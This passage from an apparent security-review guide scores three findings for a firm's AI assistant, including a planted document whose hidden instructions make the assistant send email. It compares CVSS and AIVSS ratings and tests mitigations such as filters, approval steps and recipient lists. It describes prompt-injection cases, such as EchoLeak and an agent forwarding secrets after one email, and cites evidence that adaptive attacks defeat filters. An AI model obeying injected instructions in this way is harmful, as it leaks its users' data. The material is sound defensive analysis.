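The formula can also give two scores for the same fix. If the firm required an employee to approve every email, the reviewer could change "acts without approval" from 1.0 to 0, which would lower Finding C from 8.1 to 7.7. Treating the approval step as a strong mitigation instead would lower the score to 5.4.

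Most scores also end up near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical. After the uplift, seven are Critical and the other three are High. The uplift is largest where the CVSS score is lowest, so the example in which an attacker manipulates an assistant into giving inaccurate results rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP accepts that the order of findings can change, and wants owners to follow the new order. But if nearly every finding is High or Critical, the ratings do little to help an owner decide what to repair first.

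OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. The warning is sound, and it also applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if those gaps were equal. OWASP advises readers to compare severity bands and ignore small differences within them. It is also working on decision trees that would lead directly to a course of action.

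AIVSS is most useful for its list of factors. When AIVSS adds a large uplift to a low CVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do. For Finding C, that means limiting the email tool, which the reviewer had already named.

### The ratings side by side

| Finding | CVSS 4.0 | Microsoft's AI classification | AIVSS 0.8, no mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inference server without a login | 5.3, Medium | Not covered | 5.5, Medium |
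| B: index ignores file permissions | 7.1, High | Not covered | 7.4, High |
| C: hidden instructions send an email | 6.0, Medium | Important, or Critical if saving the document does not count as user interaction | 8.1, High |

The scales broadly agree on Findings A and B where they cover them. CVSS rates Finding B as more severe than Finding C because an employee can exploit B reliably and without help, while C depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. AIVSS rates C higher because the assistant's freedom to send email is central to C and irrelevant to B.

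The scales differ most on whether an employee's ordinary question counts as user interaction. It does in CVSS, because FIRST reserves "None" for attacks that need no human user other than the attacker, and Finding C needs staff to save the document in a shared folder and to ask a question that retrieves it.

FIRST's definition of Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Asking the assistant a routine question is very similar. Active interaction means a specific, conscious act, and one of FIRST's examples is placing files in a particular directory before running code, so a strict reader might count saving the document as Active. Passive is the better choice because staff file such documents every week, can use any shared folder, and don't have to override a warning. Choosing Active instead would change the score by only 0.1 points.

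Security researchers often use "zero-click" without addressing whether ordinary use of an assistant counts as user interaction. Wiz's guide to the OWASP list describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft patched in May 2025, as needing no user interaction. An attacker sent one crafted email, and Copilot leaked confidential data. An assistant of this kind normally reads an email when a user's request retrieves it, so the description seems not to count ordinary use as interaction.

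There is a good argument for that view. User interaction lowers a CVSS score because an attacker who needs a user's help may not get it. If one question in 100 retrieves the planted document, the attacker gets that help about five times a day. Needing a user to ask a question is hardly an obstacle here, yet counting it lowers Finding C from 8.2 to 6.0. If CVSS counted no interaction, the AIVSS score would also rise, from 8.1 to 9.2 (Critical).

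The reviewer should still choose Passive, because CVSS scores are comparable only if everyone uses FIRST's definitions. The reviewer can explain beside the score that the interaction is routine and offers little protection, and the firm can give the repair a higher priority for that reason.

Under Microsoft's scale, saving the document matters more than asking the question. The crafted email in EchoLeak arrived without any action by the victim, but in Finding C an employee has to save the attacker's document to a shared folder, which takes at least one click. Important is therefore the more natural rating. If the firm later indexed incoming email, nobody would have to save anything, and the rating would probably become Critical. The CVSS score would stay at 6.0 because someone would still have to ask a question.

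OWASP designs a severity scale itself, yet it misapplies the User Interaction metric in its example of the manipulated assistant. It sets the metric to Active in the CVSS vector because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue," but FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting the metric to None raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6.

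### Findings about harmful content

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues that CVSS suits security flaws in AI systems but not harmful content. If a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, CVSS can rate the loss of confidentiality. If the chatbot produces hateful language on request, no data has leaked or changed and the service still works, so all the impact metrics would be None and the score would be 0.0, although the owner might consider the incident serious.

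Barlow recommends that each owner define severity in advance, according to the kind of harm, the audience and the worst outcome for that organisation. Hateful text in marketing for a children's book would rate far higher than the same text on an internal page. She also wants the rating to reflect the outcome and how easily someone can repeat it, not how clever the jailbreak was. Barlow writes for Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws and designs such severity tables with its customers, so the advice promotes its service. The point about CVSS still holds because FIRST itself puts reputation and legal requirements outside the scale. Microsoft also treats harmful content separately, deciding only whether a report is in scope for investigation and giving it no severity rating.

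Nobody can compare ratings from an owner-defined table with another organisation's. In a security review, it makes sense to list content problems separately, with their own scale, so that a manager does not read "High" for an offensive answer as equivalent to "High" for a stolen file.

The cause of a bad answer determines which list it belongs in. If the firm's assistant invents a load limit for a bridge, the error is dangerous, but CVSS does not apply because no attacker is involved. CVSS does apply if a subcontractor's planted document makes the assistant give a false limit, because an attacker has then damaged the integrity of the answer. FIRST provides an environmental value called Safety for attacks that could predictably cause a major injury or death. The reviewer didn't test whether a planted document could change an engineering figure, so the report should list this among the untested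 risks and leave it unrated.

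## How far raters agree, and how to justify a rating

The firm's reviewer scored Finding C at 6.0 after deciding that an employee's routine question counts as user interaction. Another reviewer could have decided otherwise and reported 8.2. Studies show that people who use CVSS at work often disagree in this way, so a reviewer needs to give readers more than the score.

### How consistently people use CVSS 3.1

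*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 active CVSS users who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Before the survey, the researchers asked 21 experienced users which metrics and flaws caused arguments. They then chose eight flaws and three metrics: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. Scope, which existed only in version 3, indicates whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. Each survey participant rated four of the flaws from short descriptions.

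| Flaw | Metric | Participants' answers | Correct answer under FIRST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network about 70%, Local 30% | Network |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local about 60%, Network 40% | Local |
| Interception of a banking app's traffic | Attack Vector | Network about 60%, Adjacent nearly 30% | Network |
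| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 76% | Required |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 58% | Required |
| Five of the eight flaws | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, Changed 40%, for each flaw | Changed for two, Unchanged for three |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. The reflected kind requires the victim to click a crafted link, while the stored kind runs when the victim opens a page they would visit anyway. Many participants felt that an ordinary visit should not count as interaction. The same question applies to Finding C.

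The answers on Scope hardly varied from flaw to flaw, although the correct answer did. One participant said asking ten people gets you "10 coin tosses".

Participants also rated a web server that reveals its version and a cookie without a common protection, two weaknesses that help an attacker but do no harm on their own. CVSS gives a weakness with no impact a score of 0.0, but fewer than one participant in ten gave either one that score. One participant chose the Physical attack vector arbitrarily to bring the score down to Low.

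Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their four flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these people, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, ranging from 34% for the server version to 56% for the cookie. Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

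Experience made no measurable difference to how well people rated. Those who consulted FIRST's documents while rating did better, as did those who correctly answered questions about the documents. But about 30% had never read them, and 57% misunderstood the Availability metric, which concerns whether a service works, not whether its data is available. FIRST's training courses had no measurable effect either, though only 11 participants had taken the course for version 3.1, too few to judge it.

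Wunder and colleagues mainly blame CVSS itself, because its metrics are unclear and its guidance is spread over three documents. They recommend that FIRST put the guidance in one place, build more of it into the online calculator, define the three metrics more precisely, and specify whether people should score weaknesses that do no harm on their own.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers deliberately picked metrics that cause arguments. The participants also worked alone from a short description, whereas at work they usually know the product and can ask colleagues. But the researchers did not analyse agreement on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which depend more on context, and Finding B's rating depends heavily on confidentiality.

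### CVSS 4.0 and AI findings

CVSS 4.0 replaced Scope with separate ratings for the impact on other systems, according to Barlow's *Adoption of CVSS v4.0 vulnerability assessment calculator* (2025). This may only have moved the difficulty from Scope to the new ratings. In a forum thread, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the open-source wiki XWiki asked how to rate the impact of cross-site scripting on other systems. VulnCheck found that VulDB alone had published 49% of the CVEs with a CVSS 4.0 score. VulDB consistently rates the impact on other systems as "None", which lowers nearly all its scores.

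There appears to be no published study of how consistently people answer the CVSS 4.0 questions. Wunder's research group at FAU, a German university, sought participants for one in its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), but does not seem to have released results. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares NVD's scores with those of the organisations that issue CVE numbers, but only for version 3.1.

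The closest study of AI findings is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which examined a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats to the protocol, using the eleven CVSS 4.0 base metrics and ten factors from OWASP's AIVSS. When two people rated the same threat, their answers led to the same severity band 92.3% of the time.

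That is much better than the CVSS 3.1 results, but the method made agreement easier. The raters had practised on two examples, and the bands came from an older AIVSS formula that averages the CVSS score with the sum of the AI factors, so two raters whose CVSS scores differed by two points could be only one point apart. A measure that allows for chance agreement gave 0.80, where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The published figures cover only the bands, so they do not show how often raters agreed on a particular CVSS metric.

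A reasonable reviewer might score Finding C differently, as one of the study's own vectors shows. Aviv and colleagues scored a case in which planted text influences a shopping agent. They chose Passive for User Interaction, as the firm's reviewer did for Finding C, but None for Attack Requirements. Using None for Finding C would make it High.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) measured agreement on the strength of security controls, which is a different task. Two assessors scored 30 cases from 0 to 3; their scores matched in 60% of cases and differed by at most one level in 96.7%. Most disagreements arose when a document described a control but the assessors had no file or setting to inspect.

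### Whether the formula matches expert opinion

Even if two people give the same answers, the formula that turns them into a score could be wrong. Mell, Spring and colleagues tested the CVSS 3 formula for NIST in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022). They selected the 66 most common vectors, which covered 90% of the flaws NVD had scored under version 3.1. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared the vectors two at a time, judging which was more severe and whether the difference was large. The experts were told to use their own opinion and ignore the existing scores.

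The researchers combined the answers into one ranking by a voting method, then calculated which scores fitting that ranking were closest to the CVSS scores. The average difference was 0.13 points. A second calculation minimized the largest difference, bringing it down to 0.40 points. Only one of the 66 vectors was in the wrong severity band, with a CVSS score of 6.8 where the ranking implied 7.2.

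The formula therefore reproduces the group's opinion well, but individual experts often disagreed. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of the pairs of vectors, and for 14.4% of the pairs each thought a different vector was worse. One expert repeated the exercise and changed their answer for 27.9% of the pairs.

The test also leaves out 2,430 less common vectors and does not measure whether the experts' opinions match the harm that flaws cause. Mell and colleagues agree with critics that the formula's arithmetic has no theoretical justification, and defend the scores only as a way to rank flaws. The result does not apply to CVSS 4.0, which calculates its scores differently.

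A single disputed answer can move Finding C's score by more than two points, far more than the average error of 0.13 points. A reviewer will therefore gain more from checking the answers than from checking the formula.

The CVSS version can also change the rating. Tokarev and Itach score each of the llama.cpp server flaws described earlier at 9.2 (Critical) under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 (High) under 3.1. If an owner's policy allowed a week to fix Critical flaws and a month for High ones, the choice of version would decide the deadline. For earlier versions, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that the same 113 flaws averaged 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3.

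### Rough sorting and the value of a vector

Many CVSS users know about these problems and still find the scores useful for rough sorting. About three quarters of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey called CVSS useful, and one valued it as "rough guidance" for setting priorities. This is reasonable for an organisation that has thousands of scan results and cannot study each one, because a flaw that scores 9.8 probably deserves attention before one that scores 3.1.

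Sorting by CVSS still leaves out much of what an owner needs to know. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found almost no agreement beyond chance between CVSS and three other rating systems, including EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw. A high CVSS score is therefore weak evidence that an attack is likely, though the disagreement doesn't prove that CVSS is wrong, because the systems measure different things.

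Rough sorting also fails when scores are close. The firm's findings score 5.3, 6.0 and 7.1, and changing one answer could change their order. With only three findings, the managers can read the reasons instead of relying on the order.

If a review gives a CVSS vector and a reason for each disputed metric, readers can see where they disagree with the reviewer. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares NVD's and HackerOne's metric ratings for 22 flaws, and 140 of the 176 ratings match. For CVE-2025-23168, they differ only on the three impact metrics, which HackerOne rated Low and NVD rated High. NVD's reason for its confidentiality rating is "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed". HackerOne could respond by naming something that limits the leak.

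A poor reason is much less helpful. For CVE-2024-7450, scored under CVSS 4.0, NVD again chose High where the other organisation chose Low. NVD explains only that it made the assessment before a particular programme began, so readers can see which metrics are in dispute but have no argument to check.

### Writing the rationale

The rationale should begin with the attacker's starting position, such as "an employee with an ordinary account", because several metrics depend on it. It should then explain each metric that a competent reviewer might score differently, especially if the difference would move the finding to another severity band. Each explanation should include the relevant part of FIRST's definition and evidence the reader can inspect, such as a test log, a setting or a line of code.

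The reviewer should describe the demonstrated impact separately from the worst plausible impact. Testers often stop early to avoid doing harm, so a rating based only on what they did could be too low. But a worst case is plausible only if there is evidence for each step beyond the test. For Finding B, the code shows that the search ignores permissions on every file, but there is no evidence that an employee could use the search to delete a file.

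Readers also need to know which facts would raise or lower the rating, and by how much. An owner who disagrees can then look for those facts instead of arguing about the number.

A second person should rate each finding using the description, the evidence and FIRST's definitions, without seeing the first reviewer's vector, score or severity label. They should answer the questions before calculating a score, as the raters in Aviv and colleagues' study did. This makes it harder to choose answers that produce a desired result, as the participant who picked the Physical attack vector did. The two reviewers then compare their answers metric by metric, discuss the differences and keep both original vectors on file.

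The extra work is modest, since participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey typically spent five minutes on a rating. A reviewer working alone could repeat the rating after a week or two, which may catch a careless answer but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the definitions.

Two people can also agree on a wrong answer. In the Adobe Acrobat example, about 60% of participants chose the correct attack vector. Two people picked at random from such a group would agree about 52% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases both would be wrong. Reviewers should therefore check commonly disputed metrics against the definitions even when they agree with each other.

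Practice may also help. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested a tool that highlights keywords in descriptions of flaws. The tool did not consistently improve accuracy among 389 people recruited online, but they got better with practice. Professional reviewers may benefit less from practice, but trying a few of FIRST's worked examples beforehand takes little time.

**Changes requested by the owner.** Owners often see a draft and may ask for a different rating. Some requests are justified, because the owner knows things about the system that the reviewer does not. The report should record who asked, when and why, what evidence they gave, and the vector before and after. It should also include requests the reviewer refused, so that later readers can judge whether the reviewer was right.

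### The rationale for Finding B

> Finding B scores 7.1, High ...

Suppose the managing director asks the reviewer to lower the rating to Medium because "only employees can log in". The reviewer can reply that the score already reflects this, so lowering it again would count the login requirement twice. Privileges Required is Low because an attacker needs an account, and the score would be 8.7 if no account were needed.

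The request also doesn't account for who the attacker is. The directors' folder is restricted to keep out other employees, all of whom can log in. An outsider who stole one employee's password would have the same access.

The managing director could make a better case by showing that the files are less sensitive than the reviewer assumed. The report would then give the adjusted score of 5.7 beside the base score of 7.1, with the firm's reasons.

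The reviewer adds a note to the rationale:

> On 27 November 2026, the managing director asked for a Medium rating because only employees can log in. The reviewer declined because the Privileges Required metric already reflects this. The firm offered no evidence about the sensitivity of the files, and the vector did not change.

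## Judging a mitigation complete or partial

Once the firm has made its repairs, its managers need to know whether each one has ended the problem or only reduced it. The reviewer calls the mitigation complete or partial after asking four questions:

1. Does the measure close every known route to the harm?
2. Does it hold if the model follows the attacker's instructions?
3. Does it apply everywhere, including at entry points that developers add later?
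4. Has it passed a retest?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no" or "nobody knows yet", the mitigation is partial. The reviewer then states the residual risk in the report and names the person who accepts it. A partial mitigation can still be worth having, and sometimes nothing better exists.

The reviewer has to state the harm first, because a measure can be complete against one harm and useless against another. A list of permitted recipients may stop the assistant from emailing strangers, but it won't stop a planted document from putting a false load limit into an answer. The reviewer then assumes that the model produces whatever the attacker wants and checks whether the harm can still happen. The verdict can't be converted into AIVSS's mitigation factor, which reduces a score regardless of which routes remain open.

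The table applies the test to seven measures the engineering firm might choose.

| Measure | Closes every known route? | Holds if the model follows the attacker? | Applies everywhere? | Passed a retest? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: login on the inference server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete |
| A: network rule for the office | No | Yes | No | No, it failed from a home laptop | Partial |
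| B: instruction in the system prompt | No | No | No | Not worth running | Partial |
| B: permission check at retrieval | Yes, if it uses current permissions | Yes | Yes, if every search passes through it | Yes | Complete |
| C: input filter | No | No | Only where developers install it | Yes, but only for the documents tried | Partial |
| C: approval by an employee | No | Only if the employee notices | Yes | Yes, for the screen but not for the staff | Partial |
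| C: list of the firm's own addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete |

### Finding A: a login or a network rule

The harm in Finding A is unauthorized use of the inference server. The firm could set the server to require a key that only the application holds. The model doesn't check the key, so no prompt can affect the result. To retest, the reviewer sends requests with no key and with a wrong key to every endpoint, since a server might protect the chat endpoint but not the one for replacing models. If a separate program checks the key, the reviewer also confirms that nobody can bypass that program to reach the server.

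The IT manager might prefer a network rule that blocks the office's staff machines, which takes a few minutes to write. But laptops that connect from home could get addresses from a range the rule omits. A retest from an office desk would pass, while an infected laptop at home could still use the server. Adding the missing range would close that route until the firm set up another network and forgot to update the rule. A rule that refused every machine except the application's own would cover new networks automatically, so it could be a complete mitigation.

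### Finding B: a permission check or an instruction

In Finding B, the harm is that an employee obtains text from a file they aren't allowed to open. A developer could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to withhold such text. However, the model has no information about who is allowed to open which file, and the restricted passage would already be in its input. Users can also get around such instructions, as in Include Security's token-reset example.

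The search function should perform the check and fetch only passages the employee may open. Include Security describes a design in which the application attaches the user's login token to each request, where the model cannot reach it, and other software uses the token to decide what to allow. The model can influence what the application asks for but not whose rights apply. The firm's search function should also take the employee's identity from the login session, never from text the model wrote.

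Even then, two less obvious routes may remain. If the index copies permission changes only at night, searches can use outdated permissions for up to a day, which is the delay NVIDIA warns about. Conversations saved before the repair can also bring restricted passages back into the prompt. The firm can close these routes by looking up current permissions at each search and deleting the affected conversations. If it accepts the delay instead, the mitigation is partial, but the residual risk is small and easy to describe.

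The retest should use several accounts and the real database, and cover every function that reads the index. Open WebUI's flaws showed that a correct filter in the application has no effect if the database does not apply it.

### Finding C: filters and model training

In June 2026, the security companies Imperva and Varonis published weaknesses in OpenClaw, the self-hosted AI agent. The Hacker News' *New Attacks Trick OpenClaw AI Agent Into Running Code and Leaking Secrets* (2026) reports that a new version fixed the weakness Imperva found, in which the agent followed instructions hidden in shared contacts and location pins. Varonis sent its own test agent a single plain email, and the agent forwarded fake access keys and customer data to an outside address. No patch can close that weakness, so owners have to limit what the agent may do, and the same applies to Finding C.

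David C explains the difference using the "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". In his December 2025 guidance for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, he tells risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it, and to look for sellers who understand how their product reduces it.

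Evaluations published in 2026 support that advice. An input filter checks documents for hidden instructions before the model receives them, and its developers often test it against a fixed set of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to earlier results. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

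*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that many organisations could host. Averaged over the defences tested, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

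Filters can also block text that people need. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in which the agent had to follow helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a request to log in before paying. With no defence and no attack, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. The PIGuard filter reduced that to 10%, and another filter to zero. A third filter did not harm ordinary work, but 27% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38% without a defence. An engineering firm would have the same problem because its specifications are full of legitimate instructions to contractors.

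Training a model to resist injections has similar limits. Li and colleagues found that attacks on Meta SecAlign, an open-weight model trained for this purpose, succeeded 1.9% of the time on an older benchmark and 9.0% on theirs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the same model and more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences examined.

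Newer models do better but still fail against a persistent attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 attempts and 66% at the largest budget tested.

Most of these attackers could see which attempts worked, whereas a subcontractor who plants a document at the firm would probably learn only of successes. But the firm runs an open-weight model, so an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy without leaving failed attempts in the firm's logs.

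A filter or a better-trained model can still make an attack less likely or less harmful. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues placed secrets in a system prompt and let an automated attacker try to extract them. Each defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks when used alone. When the researchers combined these defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and those leaks were minor.

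### Finding C: approval or a fixed list

The firm could require an employee to approve each email. Include Security recommends a confirmation step outside the model, so the application's code should display the real address and the full text. The model cannot skip this step, but an employee can still approve a harmful message. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

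Employee approval might not stop the attack even if employees are fairly careful. If the model follows the planted instructions 15% of the time and employees approve one in ten of the resulting emails, each retrieval of the document gives the attack a 1.5% chance of success. At five retrievals a day, the chance of at least one success within 20 working days is about 78%. The real figure could be lower, because an employee who noticed a strange request might report it, but the firm cannot be sure that anyone would.

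Approval is probably weakest when the employee's request is vague. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let the action depend on the content than when they specified it. An employee who asks the assistant to "deal with this letter" has no clear expectation to compare the proposed email with.

A fixed list of recipients doesn't depend on anyone's attention, because the email tool's code refuses every other address. But if the list includes clients and subcontractors, a subcontractor on it could plant a document and receive another client's specification. To keep text inside the firm, the list must contain only the firm's own addresses, and those mailboxes must not automatically forward messages outside the firm. The code must also check every field that can hold an address, including CC and BCC, and the model must not be able to edit the list.

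Deep and colleagues found some support for controls of this kind. They tested a fixed check in the application's code that blocked any response containing parts of the system prompt, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they counted leaks by searching for much the same text as the check blocked, so a secret that the model had encoded could have passed the check and gone uncounted. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells tools for verifying such defences. A recipient list avoids the encoding problem because it works regardless of what the message contains.

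The disadvantage is that staff could no longer use the assistant to email clients. The recommended compromise was to let the assistant email listed addresses freely and require approval for all others. This keeps the tool useful, but the mitigation is partial because approved emails can still go to unlisted addresses.

### Designs that limit a misled model

A recipient list suits an assistant with one tool. Researchers have designed systems that apply the same principle to agents with many tools.

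One approach separates untrusted text from tool use by splitting the work between two models. The planning model reads the employee's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. The quarantined model reads documents and returns values, such as a date or a summary, but cannot call any tools. If an employee asks the assistant to email the load figures in a report to a colleague, the planning model chooses the recipient before the quarantined model reads the report. Hidden instructions in the report could falsify the figures but not redirect the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, as an example of this pattern.

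CaMeL also tracks where data came from, using inherited source labels like Sightline's, and checks those labels against a policy before a tool acts. The email tool might accept an address the employee typed but refuse one taken from a subcontractor's document.

Such a policy also blocks some legitimate work. If an employee asks the assistant to send meeting minutes to everyone named in them, the addresses have to come from the document. The next table shows the measured effect on legitimate work. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, and DRIFT makes a plan first but can revise it.

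| Design and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy checks, banking tasks (Garby and colleagues) | 67% | 38% | 1 of 240; 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, open-ended tasks (Li and colleagues) | 53% | 0% | 38%; 0% |
| Progent, open-ended tasks (Li and colleagues) | 53% | 7% | 38%; 2% |
| DRIFT, open-ended tasks (Li and colleagues) | 53% | 30% | 38%; 1% |
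| Progent, small open-weight model (Narisetty and colleagues) | 45% | 27% | 26%; 4% |

The banking figures come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). Both results use CaMeL's two-model design, so comparing them shows what the policy checks add. The design alone stopped almost every attack. Adding the checks stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks. The attacks were also a fixed set, so a determined attacker might have got more past the two-model design.

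*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's performance loss as comparatively modest, which fits CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, the benchmark it was first tested on. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a plan that changes during the task, while all of their own tasks do. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which ruled out one way of completing a blocked task. An assistant that mostly answers questions about documents would probably lose less performance than these figures suggest.

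Garby and colleagues reduced this drawback with an agent that tests its plan on artificial data and can mark a particular source as trusted in advance. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and tracking always on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

There is a good case for calling such a design complete. Garby and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that a plan with no declarations of trust cannot get past the checks on the tools, even if the attacker fully controls the model. The design therefore satisfies the second question in a way that no filter can.

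The proof assumes that developers have labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the labels can fail when a user pastes in an attacker's text, because the system then treats it as the user's own. One system they describe treats unlabelled data as trusted.

Some tasks also require the agent to act on what a document says. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent exploited such tasks. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the agent's ability to trust such files blocked the attack, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

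These designs do not prevent some other harms. A poisoned document can still lead the model to write a misleading summary without calling any tool. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the agent sends an innocent-looking email only when an account balance is above a certain amount. The CaMeL paper demonstrates leaks of this general kind.

Progent raises a different doubt because, by default, a language model writes and updates its rules. Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this with an attack designed to make that model permit a harmful action. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% of ordinary ones. The researchers acknowledge that their attack may have been weak, and their company builds products on this kind of defence. A reviewer should call Progent partial when a model writes its rules, and could consider a stricter verdict for fixed rules written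 by an engineer.

The reviewer should therefore name the harm that the mitigation prevents, as in "complete against emails to addresses taken from documents", because "complete against prompt injection" would overstate what any of these designs can do.

### Why a clean retest is not proof

As in the original tests, a fixed rule needs only a few trials, but a measure that depends on the model's behaviour needs many. Suppose the firm installs a filter and the planted document fails in all 60 runs. The filter has almost certainly helped, because an attack that still worked 15% of the time would hardly ever fail 60 times in a row. But the result is also compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, the attack would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries, which the firm's staff would supply in ten working days. The reviewer would need about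 2,900 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the chance over 50 tries was below 5%.

Repeated runs of the same attack also provide less information than independent runs. On the harder banking tests, Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all 141 attacked runs with two of the three models. These were 47 combinations of task and attack, run three times each, so the researchers based the confidence interval on 47. The interval for the true rate of resistance was 92.4% to 100%. Counting all 141 runs as independent would have raised the lower limit to about 97%.

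The reviewer should retest a filter with new documents as well as the original, because the developers may have used the original to adjust the filter. The report should list the model and software versions again.

### A fix that existed only on paper

Conventional flaws need retests too. In *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports describes a flaw that public databases listed as fixed although it remained. The organisation was building a prototype to answer questions such as which lightweight snowblower was rated highest. The prototype used a component from LangChain, a library for LLM applications, that ran code written by the model. An attacker who influenced the model could therefore run commands on the server.

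Include Security reviewed the prototype and found a CVE for the component, for which NVD recommended upgrading to version 0.0.325 or later. Include Security then read the code and found that the function meant to clean the model's code removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around it. A reviewer who checked only the version number would have marked the flaw as fixed.

This happened in three steps. An early fix stopped some of the attacks in the original report but not others. Developers then discussed running the code in an isolated environment, but a bot closed the discussions before anyone agreed on a solution. Finally, a change described as retiring the dangerous code only moved it to a directory for experimental features. A published demonstration of the attack still worked on the latest version.

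Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed the component and began trying alternatives. Removing a dangerous feature is often the easiest way to mitigate a finding completely, as long as the retest confirms that the feature is gone.

### How often owners fix AI findings

The largest published dataset on repairs comes from penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests that Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and LLM applications as high-risk, and 12% of findings overall. Owners had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% in Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), but this was still the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through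 which programs call each other, was 77.3% according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*.

Cobalt's public summaries don't explain whether "resolved" findings include those marked "Accepted Risk", which the owner has decided not to repair. If they do, owners repaired fewer than 38%. Cobalt's *Finding States* has a separate state, "Fixed", for findings that testers could no longer reproduce in a retest. Failure to reproduce a prompt injection is weak evidence that it has been fixed, and prompt injection is by far the most frequent AI weakness on Cobalt's list.

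In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to faults in models that security staff often cannot fix directly. That may be part of the reason, but owners can still limit what a model's output can do, as the email tool in Finding C shows. AI tests are also relatively new, so owners may have had less time to fix the problems found.

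The 38% may not describe a typical organisation either. In Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report*, Cyentia's co-founder Wade Baker explains that organisations together have resolved about half of their high-risk findings, but the median organisation has resolved 86%. Organisations with many findings tend to resolve a smaller share of them, which lowers the overall rate. The same could be true of AI findings.

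Cobalt's clients chose to pay for tests, so they may care more about security than other organisations and repair more. They may also send Cobalt the applications that worry them most, which would raise the share of high-risk findings. Cobalt also benefits from figures that make regular testing look necessary. The data are useful evidence that many AI findings stay open after the report arrives, but the engineering firm can't use them to estimate how likely it is to finish its own repairs.

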